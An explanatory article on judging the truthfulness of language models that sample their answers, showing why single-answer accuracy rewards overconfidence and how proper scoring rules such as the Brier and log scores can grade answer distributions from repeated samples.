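# Judging the truthfulness of a system that samples its answers: scoring distributions instead of single outputs

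## What does it mean for a system that samples its answers to be truthful?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models and write their replies by drawing at random from those probabilities, so their replies to the same question may differ in wording and sometimes in substance. Testers usually measure factual accuracy by asking each question, marking the reply right or wrong, and reporting the percentage right, which takes little account of this variation. They can also grade the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, much as they would grade a weather forecaster's predictions. Statisticians have long had methods for grading probability forecasts, and these can be applied to language models, with some difficulty.

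A small demonstration shows why the choice matters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They used the model's app on 11 May 2025, and their prompt requested a day and month only if the model knew them. Three attempts produced three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

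The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then annotated the repeated replies to 22 of the questions by hand. It published the first results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic matters such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact judged the replies on factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency, which meant giving "materially the same answer" over time and under different wordings. The chatbots were reliable and accurate on many questions, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive topics. But Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

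Inconsistency was real but far from universal, and it had more than one possible cause. Over ten weeks, a company can update its chatbot, a web search can return new pages, and the facts themselves can change, so a reply that differs from yesterday's may not be a different draw from the same probabilities. The three attempts at a birthday are a clearer example of sampling, though a very small one.

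### From next tokens to an answer distribution

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In sampling, the software around the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose "15" has probability 0.10 as the start of the birthday reply, and "-06" has probability 0.20 after "15". Then "15-06" will come up 2% of the time.

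Temperature is a setting that sharpens the next-token probabilities before sampling when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so the output is no longer random. The model still computes probabilities, but someone who sees only the replies can't observe them.

Kalai and colleagues think that generating text word by word matters little, statistically, as a cause of false answers. Any probability distribution over whole texts implies a probability for each next word, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, rather than to the model starting sentences it cannot finish truthfully. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion post for general readers, explains that in the first stage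 of training a model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text, with no statements labelled true or false. Spelling errors fade as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no algorithm, however advanced, could learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photograph, even if it were trained on photographs labelled with birthdays.

A distribution over strings differs from a distribution over answers because several strings can express the same answer. For example, "03-07", "3 July" and "It's the third of July" all give the same date. If a model produces them with probabilities 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, it gives the answer 3 July with probability 0.09. Adding up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning gives the answer distribution, written *q*, which is the set of probabilities with which a model, at given decoding settings,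 gives each distinct answer to a question. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as many now do, the sum also includes every line of reasoning that ends in the same answer.

Grouping answers takes judgement. "Sometime in autumn" and "30 September" may be the same answer for someone buying a present in good time, but not for someone filling in a form. Full Fact found a harder case, in which several chatbots described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. An assessor who groups answers that say where a rule applies with answers that don't will find the model consistent, but separating them may show that it gives a true answer in some samples and a misleading one in others. Every figure about *q* depends on such a decision, as well as on the decoding settings and the exact wording of the prompt.

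### Three questions about one reply

People who call a chatbot untruthful may have any of three complaints in mind, and each calls for different evidence:

1. Is this reply false?
2. How often are replies to this question false?
3. Does the spread of replies reflect the evidence?

Whether a reply is false depends on the reply and the world. "15-06" is false as a statement of Kalai's birthday, whatever else the model might have produced. People use the word "hallucination" for single replies in this sense, meaning a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Kalai and colleagues distinguish hallucinations that contradict the user's own prompt from those that contradict the training data or external reality. The false birthday is of the second kind. Their example of the first kind is a question about how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered "2"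 or "3" in ten independent trials, and two other chatbots of spring 2025 did about as badly, with answers as high as "6" and "7".

How often replies are false is a matter of the model's success rate on the question: the probability that a fresh draw answers it correctly. One reply is thin evidence about that. Even three wrong dates in a row leave room for doubt, since a model that was right half the time would produce such a run once in eight tries. (Nobody would guess that DeepSeek-V3 was right about Kalai half the time, but that is because of what we know about birthdays, and the three replies alone do not establish it.)

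Averaging over many questions raises a different problem. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT judge 719 hypotheses from business research. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports that they asked it ten times whether research had upheld each hypothesis. ChatGPT was correct 76.5% of the time in 2024, with GPT-3.5, and 80% in 2025, with GPT-5 mini. Guessing gets about half of such items right, so Cicek and colleagues put the chance-adjusted accuracy in 2025 at only 60%. HealthDay's *AI gets a D when judging scientific medical claims* reports that Cicek also complained that identical prompts drew different answers.

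Two very different models can both have a single-sample accuracy of about 80%, where single-sample accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when asked each one once. One model might have a 0.8 chance of being right on every hypothesis. Another might always be right on 575 hypotheses and always wrong on the remaining 144. Asking the first model each question several times and taking the majority answer would remove most of its errors. Asking the second model again would change nothing, and its consistency might even reassure a user who had received a false answer.

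### The running example: A, B and C

To judge whether the spread of a model's answers reflects the evidence, we need an account of what the evidence supports. Suppose the question is where a minor painter was born, and the model's training text points mostly to town A, less often to town B, and occasionally to town C. The evidence supports A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

One objection to those numbers is that the painter was born in one town, however poor the records are, so it makes no sense to say that the birthplace is 60% one town and 30% another. A perfectly informed model would put all its probability on the true answer.

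The objection is right about the painter, but the numbers describe how often each answer is right across questions that look alike to the model. Suppose the model has the same pattern of evidence on a thousand questions, and in each we label the best-supported candidate A, the next B and the last C. A is the true answer in 600 of the questions, B in 300 and C in 100. Each question has exactly one true answer, but the model has no information that separates the 600 from the other 400. We call these frequencies the evidence probabilities, written *p*. A model with better information would sort the thousand questions into finer classes, each with its own *p*, and in the limit every class would have a single answer with probability 1.

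The answer distribution *q* need not match *p*. Suppose two models answer the thousand questions. The first always answers A. The second answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its *q* equals *p*. On a question where B is true, the first model has a success rate of 0 and the second has a success rate of 0.3. Where A is true, the rates are 1 and 0.6.

It is not obvious which of the two models is more truthful. The model that always answers A never gives an unlikely answer, but it is wrong on 400 questions and shows no doubt about them, however often anyone asks. The other model's answers vary in roughly the right proportions, so a user who asks repeatedly can see its doubt, but it will sometimes answer C when its own evidence favours A by six to one. Single-answer marking prefers the model that always answers A, and the mathematics of scoring rules shows exactly why.

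The spreading model's virtue here is calibration, meaning that its probabilities match frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, the answers that the spreading model gives with probability 0.6 are right 60% of the time. The model that always answers A gives that answer with probability 1 but is right only 60% of the time, so its *q* is overconfident when read as a forecast.

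A model's spread of answers can reflect the evidence faithfully even when almost every answer drawn from it is false, and the birthday case may be an example. Birthdays fall fairly evenly over the year. If nothing in DeepSeek-V3's training text bore on Kalai's birthday, then *p* was close to 1 in 365 for every date, and a model whose *q* matched it would produce what Kalai and colleagues saw, a different date each time and nearly always a wrong one. Three draws are too few to show that DeepSeek-V3's spread was that even, and the appearance of 1 January, a common placeholder, might make one suspect that it wasn't.

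The letter count is harder to excuse, because the evidence was in the prompt. A model that reads tokens has no direct access to letters, so it may not distinguish between many spelling questions, and *p* for that class would then be spread out. Comparing *q* with *p* would not expose this fault, because *p* is defined by the distinctions the model does draw. A calibrated model can therefore still be quite ignorant, so calibration should not be the only measure of a model.

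Weather forecasts also differ from chatbot replies in a way that counts against scoring distributions. A forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain, and people can use that number to decide whether to carry an umbrella. A chatbot user typically receives one sampled answer and no probability. If someone asks about a drug dose and gets a false answer, it doesn't help them that nine users in ten would have got a different one. The quality of the distribution is at best indirectly useful to someone who never sees it, and this is the main reason, and a serious one, for judging each answer on its own.

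A model can also abstain with a reply such as "I don't know", which takes a share of *q* like any other reply. OpenAI sorts replies to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and regards errors as worse than abstentions. In the birthday case, abstaining was clearly the best reply, because the prompt invited it and any particular date had about one chance in 365 of being right. The best reply is less clear in the running example, where A has a 60% chance of being right. Whether the model should answer A or abstain depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

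## Why does marking one answer at a time reward the wrong distribution?

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will do. Those who forecast for the score announce something other than what they expect, which Brier called "playing the system". Brier wanted a marking scheme that wouldn't tempt forecasters to do this, and found one for forecasts that state probabilities.

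Statisticians now call such a scheme a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is a function S(q, y) that assigns a number to a forecast q when y turns out to be the true answer. Here the forecast is the model's answer distribution, and higher numbers are better. If the possible answers are right with probabilities p, the expected score of q is

S(q; p) = Σ p(y) S(q, y),

where the sum runs over all the answers. The rule is proper if S(p; p) ≥ S(q; p) for every p and q, so that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every forecast other than p does worse. This is the definition in a review by Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, who credit the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

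A strictly proper rule gives a person a reason to report their probabilities honestly. A model that samples an answer isn't reporting its probabilities, so the idea of honest reporting doesn't fit it well. But we can still use the rule to rank distributions. If we choose to treat q as a forecast, a strictly proper rule ranks q = p above every other distribution, while an improper rule can rank a different one highest.

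### Expected accuracy is linear in q

Marking one sampled reply right or wrong is also a scoring rule. If the true answer is y, a fresh draw gives that answer with probability q(y), so the average mark is simply q(y). Statisticians call this the linear score. To get its expected value we also need the chance that y is the true answer, which is p(y). Within a class of questions that look alike to the model, the draw can't depend on which answer is true, so the two probabilities multiply:

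expected accuracy = Σ p(y) q(y).

In the running example, accuracy is 0.6 q(A) + 0.3 q(B) + 0.1 q(C). Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises accuracy by 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.003, and moving one from C to A raises it by 0.005. Because the formula is linear, these gains are the same whether A started with 10% or 95%. So accuracy keeps rising until A has all the probability.

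A model that always gives the most likely answer has an accuracy of 0.60, while a model whose q matches p gets 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Since the true probabilities score 0.14 less than another distribution, accuracy is not a proper score for q. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) state in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that, in general, expected correctness is highest for any distribution that puts all its probability on the most likely answer or answers, so when there is a single most likely answer, it is optimal to give it probability 1.

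Some testers mark the model's modal answer, the one with the highest probability, instead of a random draw. Gneiting and Raftery classify this rule, the zero-one score, as proper but not strictly proper. It gives 0.60 to both of our models, and also to a model that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, because A is still the most probable answer. Marking the modal answer therefore doesn't reward q for becoming certain, but the score depends only on which answer q ranks highest.

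### The Brier, log and spherical scores

Brier's score corrects the linear score by subtracting a term. In the form used here, it is 2q(y) − Σq², where the sum runs over all the answers, right and wrong. (Brier's original was a penalty from 0 to 2, and this version is 1 minus that penalty.) The first term is twice the accuracy. The second term, Σq², penalizes concentration. It is 1 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1/3 for a model that spreads evenly over three answers. It is also the probability that two fresh draws agree, so a tester who sees only samples can estimate it.

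A line of algebra shows that the score is strictly proper. Its expected value is

2 Σ p(y) q(y) − Σ q(y)² = Σ p(y)² − Σ (p(y) − q(y))².

The model cannot affect the first term on the right. The second is a squared distance between p and q, and it is zero only when they are equal. As probability moves from B to A, the gain per point is still constant, but the penalty per point now grows with A's lead over B in q. The gain and penalty are equal when that lead is 0.3, the same as A's lead in p.

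The log score is log q(y), the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. It goes back at least to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952), which proposed a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. The spherical score is q(y) divided by the square root of Σq². *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to a 1965 paper by Roby and explains it as the cosine of the angle between the forecast and the truth, both treated as vectors.

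With natural logarithms, the two models from the running example score as follows:

| Expected score | q matches p (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Always A (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the modal answer | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Spherical score | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Log score | −0.90 | −∞ |

All three strictly proper scores rank the models in the opposite order from accuracy. On the Brier score, the always-A model earns 1 when A is true and −1 when it is not, which averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. The gap of 0.26 between the models' scores is the squared distance between their distributions, 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1². The log score penalizes the always-A model even more, because the model gives no probability to B, which is sometimes the true answer.

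The figure 0.46 appears twice in the first column because accuracy and the Brier score both equal Σp² when q equals p. Drawing Σp² as a surface above all the possible values of p shows why the Brier score is proper and accuracy is not. The surface is convex, like a bowl. For a fixed q, the expected Brier score is a flat plane that touches the bowl at p = q and lies below it everywhere else, so whatever p is, no other forecast has a higher expected score than the one that matches p. Expected accuracy is also a flat plane that meets the bowl at p = q, but its slope is wrong and it cuts through, so for some values of p it lies above the surface. McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 showed that, apart from some irregular cases, every proper score for a finite list of answers comes from a convex surface in this way. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Savage used the theory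 as a foundation for subjective probability, in a decade when meteorologists, economists and psychologists were also adopting it.

When there are more than two possible answers, the log score is the only strictly proper score that depends only on the probability given to the true answer. The others also depend on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers, which can look unfair. For example, if the first of three answers is true, a forecast of (0.5, 0.5, 0) gets a Brier score of 0.50, while (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) gets a better score, 0.55, despite giving the true answer less probability.

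Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, found that such cases are not rare. Several American universities hold multiple-choice exams in which students assign a probability to every option. If examiners had applied the Brier score to five years of Stanford midterms, about 6% of students on a given question would have scored below a classmate who assigned less probability to the right answer.

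Bickel prefers the log score for this reason and accepts that a student who gives the right answer zero probability gets minus infinity and fails the course. Students may protect themselves beforehand by asking the examiner to replace every zero with a small number of their choosing, such as 0.001, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, proves that capping the penalty instead breaks propriety. Suppose a fourth town had a true chance of 0.0005 of being the painter's birthplace. If a log score treats every probability below 0.001 as 0.001, a model gets the same score for the fourth town whether it reports 0.0005 or 0, so it does better on average by reporting 0 and adding the 0.0005 to A. The Brier score needs no cap, which makes it more convenient for answer distributions, where zeros are common.

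Developers have trained language models with several of these scores. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a model trained on five scores, including the log, Brier and spherical scores. All of them improved on the base model's Brier score, and the versions trained on the Brier and log scores each did best on the score used to train them. Shao and colleagues found larger differences when they trained translation and summarisation models from scratch. The log score worked fastest and best, and the Brier score came last. All the scores favour the same distribution, but a model trained for a limited time may get closer to it with one score than with another.

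A proper score also guarantees only that honest forecasts score best on average. Forecasters competing for rank have a different aim, and Bickel cites a proof by Lichtendahl and Winkler that two forecasters competing under the quadratic (Brier) score should make their forecasts more extreme than their beliefs. Bickel saw little sign of this among students. It might matter more on AI leaderboards, where developers care a lot about coming first.

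### Linear scores in practice

Gneiting and Raftery show how easily a forecast can be pushed to absurd certainty when a computer picks it and the scoring formula allows it. They took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each with a two-day-ahead forecast from five runs of a weather model. They turned each set of five runs into a bell curve centred on their average, with a width of r times their spread. The typical error was 3.30 millibars but the typical spread was only 2.13, so the runs agreed with each other too closely, and a sensible r would be above 1, perhaps around 1.55.

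Four proper scores were highest at values of r between 1.62 and 2.41. The log score's 2.41 was partly due to a few extreme cases, but all four values, though different, would correctly widen the overconfident forecasts. The linear score, which here is the height of the curve at the pressure that occurred, was highest at r = 0.05, so relying on it would have made the same forecasts twenty times narrower. Another improper score, which meteorologists had already used in practice, was highest at r = 0.02.

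Training can give language models the same incentive. A common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, checks the answers a model produces and makes the right ones more probable. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is expected accuracy, so the optimum derived above applies. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model for choosing among listed options, concludes that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts that the resulting model will be overconfident.

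Both describe a small repair, which is to subtract from each reward the probability that the model gave to the answer it produced. Suppose that partway through training the model answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. A is right 60% of the time, so its reward averages 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and training makes A less common. B is right 30% of the time, so its reward averages 0.3 − 0.15 = +0.15, and B becomes more common. When q equals p, the averages are all zero and training stops shifting the probabilities. Up to a constant factor, this reward follows the slope of the Brier score.

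How much difference this makes depends on what the model can learn. Gao and colleagues point out that when every training question has one fixed answer, and the model has unlimited capacity to tell questions apart, accuracy and the Brier score have the same optimum, which is to put all the probability on the true answer. The optima differ on questions the model cannot resolve, such as those in the running example.

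Gao and colleagues trained four small models, of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. One method rewarded correct sampled answers, and the other applied the Brier score to the probabilities the model gave the options after writing out its reasoning. The Brier-trained models had better Brier scores, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. The share of questions they could answer while keeping errors to 20% was 12.3 to 38.2 percentage points higher. Their accuracy also rose somewhat. On a second task, judging whether a proposed solution to a maths problem was correct, better separation sometimes came with lower accuracy.

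The two methods differed in more than the score, so Gao and colleagues also trained models on the Brier score without its squared term, which makes it linear again. They conclude from this and a second control that using a proper score was one of two features responsible for the gains. This is fairly direct evidence that the squared term helps, although the models are tiny by current standards and multiple-choice options are much easier to score than free text.

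### What accuracy measures well

A proper score for q is not a measure of how useful a single reply is. Someone who has one day to visit the painter's birthplace should go to A. The model that matches p would send four such visitors in ten elsewhere, for no better reason than a random number, yet by the Brier score it is the better model. For a user who wants one best guess, accuracy asks for the right thing, which is the modal answer, and a developer who raises accuracy is doing that user a service. (If "I don't know" is an option, right-or-wrong marking serves the user less well, because, as Kalai and colleagues prove, abstaining is then never the best-scoring reply.)

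Accuracy does not measure how well a model represents uncertainty. Suppose a third model answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. Its expected accuracy is 0.42 + 0.015 + 0.025 = 0.46, the same as that of the model that matches p, so no number of extra test questions of this kind would separate the two by accuracy. Yet the third model gives C five times as often as B, although B is right three times as often as C. A user who sampled it repeatedly to find the likely towns would wrongly conclude that C was more likely than B. The Brier score does separate the models, giving 0.46 to the one that matches p and 0.37 to the third, as does the log score, which gives them −0.90 and −1.25.

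Accuracy can also hide differences in the probabilities behind a model's answers. Bickel describes two students facing a question with two options, A and B. The first student gives A a probability of 0.85 and the second gives it 0.51, but both choose A and get the same mark. A third student, who gives A a probability of 0.49, chooses B and gets the opposite mark, despite knowing almost exactly what the second student knows. Similarly, a model that always gives its most probable answer will answer A just as firmly when the evidence supports A at 0.51 as when it supports A at 0.99.

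## How can a distribution be graded when only samples are visible?

The Brier and log scores are computed from the answer distribution q, which testers usually cannot see. Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its token probabilities, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. A tester without those probabilities can only send the same question several times and read the replies.

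Token probabilities are of limited help, even when they are available. They make it easy to compute the probability of one particular reply, but q requires a sum over every reply with the same meaning, and there are far too many replies to list. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) note that the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, and that modern vocabularies contain well over 100,000 tokens. With a vocabulary that large, there are more than 10²⁵ possible five-token replies.

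Looking only at the most probable reply can give the wrong modal answer. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives a multiple-choice example. Suppose a model can write one option in two ways (say, with and without a leading space), each with probability 0.25, and another option in one way, with probability 0.40. The first option is the modal answer, with a total probability of 0.50, but greedy decoding produces the second.

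Aichberger and colleagues nevertheless recommend the probability of the single greedy reply as a low-compute measure of a model's uncertainty. In their experiments, it matched or beat methods that draw many samples. But this measure requires token probabilities, and it measures confidence in one wording. To grade q, we need a method that works from replies alone.

### Why sample frequencies favour overconfidence

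The obvious way to estimate q is to ask the question m times and use the frequencies of the answers. Weather forecasters tried this long ago with repeated runs of a weather model, which they treat as samples of what might happen. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) shows that putting such frequencies into the Brier score typically favours overconfident forecasts.

The problem is clearest with one reply, when the frequencies give that reply a probability of 1 and the Brier score is 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average score is then twice the accuracy minus 1, so this method is equivalent to marking single answers. The average is 0.20 for the model that always answers A and −0.08 for the model whose q matches p.

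More replies reduce the bias without removing it. On average, the sum of squared frequencies exceeds Σq² by (1 − Σq²)/m, so the score deducts too much, but only from models that vary their answers. With two replies per question, the model that matches p averages 0.19, slightly below the always-A model's 0.20. With three, it averages 0.28 and scores higher than the always-A model. But even with ten replies, the distribution with the best average score is about (0.63, 0.30, 0.07), slightly more confident than the evidence supports. Similarly, for an event with a true probability of 0.25, Ferro reports that the best-scoring forecast is 0 with two samples, 0.17 with four and 0.21 with eight.

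Ferro shows that no marking scheme can reward q = p from one reply per question, apart from trivial schemes that give every distribution the same expected mark. Under any scheme, each answer has some expected mark, and the expected mark of a model that samples its answers is the average of these, weighted by q. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the model can always do at least as well by giving the answer with the highest expected mark every time. This is a stronger objection to single-answer marking than the failure of any particular score, although it only covers replies that name an answer without stating how likely it is.

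### Two draws are enough

With two independent replies, x₁ and x₂, the problem disappears. The Brier score is 2q(y) − Σq², where y is the true answer. Each reply matches y with probability q(y), so counting the matches among two replies gives 2q(y) on average. The two replies match each other with probability Σq². Therefore

1[x₁ = y] + 1[x₂ = y] − 1[x₁ = x₂]

has the Brier score as its average, where 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. In statistical terms, it is an unbiased estimate. Computer scientists call the last term a collision, and *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) uses the same device to estimate a sum of squared probabilities.

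A tester can work out the score by hand. A pair of replies earns 1 if at least one is right, 0 if both are wrong and different, and −1 if both are wrong and the same. For the model that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chances are:

| True answer | At least one right (+1) | Both wrong, different (0) | Both wrong, same (−1) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
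| B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | −0.26 |

A, B and C are true on 60%, 30% and 10% of the questions, so the overall average is 0.444 + 0.042 − 0.026 = 0.46, which equals the Brier score we calculated from q. The always-A model averages 0.20, which also matches our earlier result.

One right reply out of two scores the same as two right replies. Ferro found that every fair score has a feature like this when there are two possible outcomes. A score is fair, in the sense Fricker and colleagues introduced in 2013, if its average over random samples is a proper score for the distribution they came from. If a perfect set of samples scored higher than a set with one miss, a model could raise its average score by never giving the less likely answer.

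The score from a single pair can only be 1, 0 or −1, so it is a poor estimate for any one question, but the errors average out over a test. On a thousand questions like those in the running example, the standard error would be about 0.03 for either model, compared with a gap of 0.26 between them.

A tester with more than two replies can average over all the pairs. Suppose ten replies contain A six times, B three times and C once. Of the 45 possible pairs, 15 are both A and 3 are both B, so the estimate of Σq² is 18/45 = 0.40, whereas squaring the frequencies would give 0.46. If A is true, the score is 1.2 − 0.40 = 0.80. Using pairs instead of squared frequencies matters most when samples are few. In Ferro's comparison of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, an equivalent correction changed the scores by about 5% and usually didn't change which forecast scored better.

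Whether to make the correction depends on what the tester wants to grade. The forecasting package `scores` makes it by default, according to its *Brier Score* tutorial. The package `scoringrules` does not, because decision-makers see only the samples and not the distribution behind them, as *Ensemble forecasts* explains. That is reasonable for a product that asks a model ten times and shows the user the frequencies, because those frequencies are the forecast. A tester grading the model itself should correct for the number of samples.

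The two-sample estimate also requires independent replies. If a tester asks for a second answer in the same conversation, the model's input includes the first answer, which the model may repeat or avoid. Ferro shows that with some kinds of dependence no useful fair score exists, and that estimating the dependence from the same samples does not solve the problem. The replies should therefore come from separate conversations, and the software should not return a stored copy of an earlier reply.

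### BrierLM

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, needed the two-sample estimate because their models don't provide token probabilities. At each step, the model produces a list of numbers that a second network turns into several tokens at once. They can sample these lists but can't compute the probability of the resulting text, so they can't use the usual measures of a language model's quality.

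BrierLM is a metric built from the estimate. At a given point in a real text, the model produces two continuations, and the formula compares their first tokens with each other and with the token that actually came next. Repeating the comparison for the first two, three and four tokens, with each sequence treated as a single outcome, gives four Brier scores in total. BrierLM is the geometric mean of the four, multiplied by 100.

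Shao and colleagues checked the metric on conventional language models, whose probabilities they could read. Across models and stages of training, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.966 and a rank correlation of −0.991 with cross-entropy, which is the log score with its sign reversed, averaged over tokens. Both correlations are negative because lower cross-entropy is better. They could then use the metric to compare the two kinds of model. A conventional model with 281 million parameters scored 6.05, and one of the new models with 371 million scored 5.72 after 44% less training computation.

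The close agreement shows that sampling can stand in for probabilities when researchers track how well models learn. It is weaker evidence about how the two measures compare on distorted distributions, because the models in the check were all of one type and differed mainly in size and amount of training. Any two sensible measures should improve together as such models learn. However, a model that never gives a true but unlikely answer would lose far more on the log score than on the Brier score. BrierLM also compares exact strings, which is appropriate for predicting text but not for grading answers, because it treats "3 July" and "the third of July" as different outcomes.

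### Why the log score needs a different method

The log score has no equivalent of the two-sample estimate. Suppose C is true and a tester draws ten replies from the model that gives C with probability 0.1. If none of them is C, which has a 35% chance of happening, the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, although the correct score is −2.30. The tester could avoid the infinity by adding a small number to every count, but the result would then depend on the number chosen.

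No formula based on a fixed number of draws can remove the bias altogether. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, explain the difficulty with a slot machine. Someone who loses a hundred bets in a row can conclude that the machine probably pays out less than 1% of the time, but can't tell whether the rate is 0.1%, 0.01% or zero. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to play again, but it has a large effect on the natural logarithm of the rate, which falls by 2.3 each time the rate drops by a factor of ten.

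Their remedy is to keep drawing until the true answer appears. If it first appears on draw K, the estimate is −(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(K − 1)), or zero if K is 1. For example, a first match on the fourth draw gives −1.83. These estimates average exactly log q(y), and their variance never exceeds about 1.64, however rare the answer is.

The method takes 1/q(y) draws on average. That is ten for an answer with probability 0.1 and 365 for a birthday that a model guesses evenly from the calendar, so the method needs the most draws on the questions the model is worst at. If the model never gives the true answer, the drawing never stops, so a tester has to set a limit and accept some bias again. Weather forecasters who fit a bell curve to their samples can use fewer draws, since *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a correction for the number of samples in that case.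 The correction doesn't apply to answers such as town names, which can't be fitted with a bell curve.

### Estimating the success rate

Many testers need only the success rate on a question, q(y), rather than the whole distribution. They can estimate it by asking the question repeatedly and counting the right answers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that this rate is often a better target for confidence estimates than the correctness of one reply.

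Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of calibration. Response calibration compares a stated confidence with whether one particular reply was right, while capability calibration compares it with the model's success rate on the question. The two coincide for a system that always gives the same output, such as a typical image classifier, but not for a model that samples. When they tested the small open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on trivia, the questions on which a single reply was wrong had success rates across the full range from 0 to 1.

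A short formula connects the two. Let s be the stated confidence, μ the success rate, and c the correctness of one reply (1 or 0). Yang and colleagues use the Brier score as a loss, so lower is better here. If the confidence is fixed before the model replies, then

average of (s − c)² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

This follows from writing s − c as (s − μ) + (μ − c) and squaring it. The average of (s − c)² is the expected response loss, and (s − μ)² is the capability loss. The cross term averages to zero because c averages μ, and the average of (μ − c)² is the variance of correctness, μ(1 − μ).

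Suppose A is true and our model answers A 60% of the time. A confidence of 0.6 has a capability loss of zero, but its expected response loss is 0.24. A forecaster would have to know the result of each random draw in advance to get a response loss of zero.

The extra term doesn't depend on s, so on average the two losses rank methods of estimating confidence in the same order, provided the methods see only the question. Using single replies adds noise. Yang and colleagues compared three methods on 21 combinations of model and dataset, simulating the choice of one random reply per question 100,000 times. In six combinations, using single replies could change which method came first. With the model gpt-oss-20b, this happened in 12.3% of simulations on a set of maths problems and in 6.0% on problems from AIME, a harder competition. These risks are fairly small and are greatest when the methods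 perform similarly anyway.

Capability calibration is more useful in practice when someone needs to know in advance how a model will do, for example to decide whether to send a question to a more expensive model. Yang and colleagues recommend response calibration for a user who already has a reply. In the running example, a random reply from the model that matches p is right 46% of the time, but a user who has the reply would want the chance that this particular reply is right, which is 60% for A and 10% for C.

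A model may also be unable to estimate its own success rate on a particular question accurately. It cannot distinguish the thousand questions about painters in the way that matters, because its success rate on each depends on which town is true. The best it can do before answering is report the average, 0.46. Perfect capability confidence would require information about the right answer that the model lacks.

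The measured success rate has sampling error. Yang and colleagues drew 100 replies per question, which gives a 95% margin of about 10 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. The error inflates the measured capability loss, because even a perfect confidence estimate will differ from the measured rate. To correct for this, they subtract m(1 − m)/(k − 1) from the loss, where m is the measured rate and k is the number of replies. The correction is 0.0024 if 60 of 100 replies are right and 0.06 if three of five are right. It is the same for every method tested on the same replies, so it doesn't change their ranking.

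### Predicting pass@k

Success rates also predict what happens when a model gets several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k replies is right. If the success rate is μ, all k replies are wrong with probability (1 − μ)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ.

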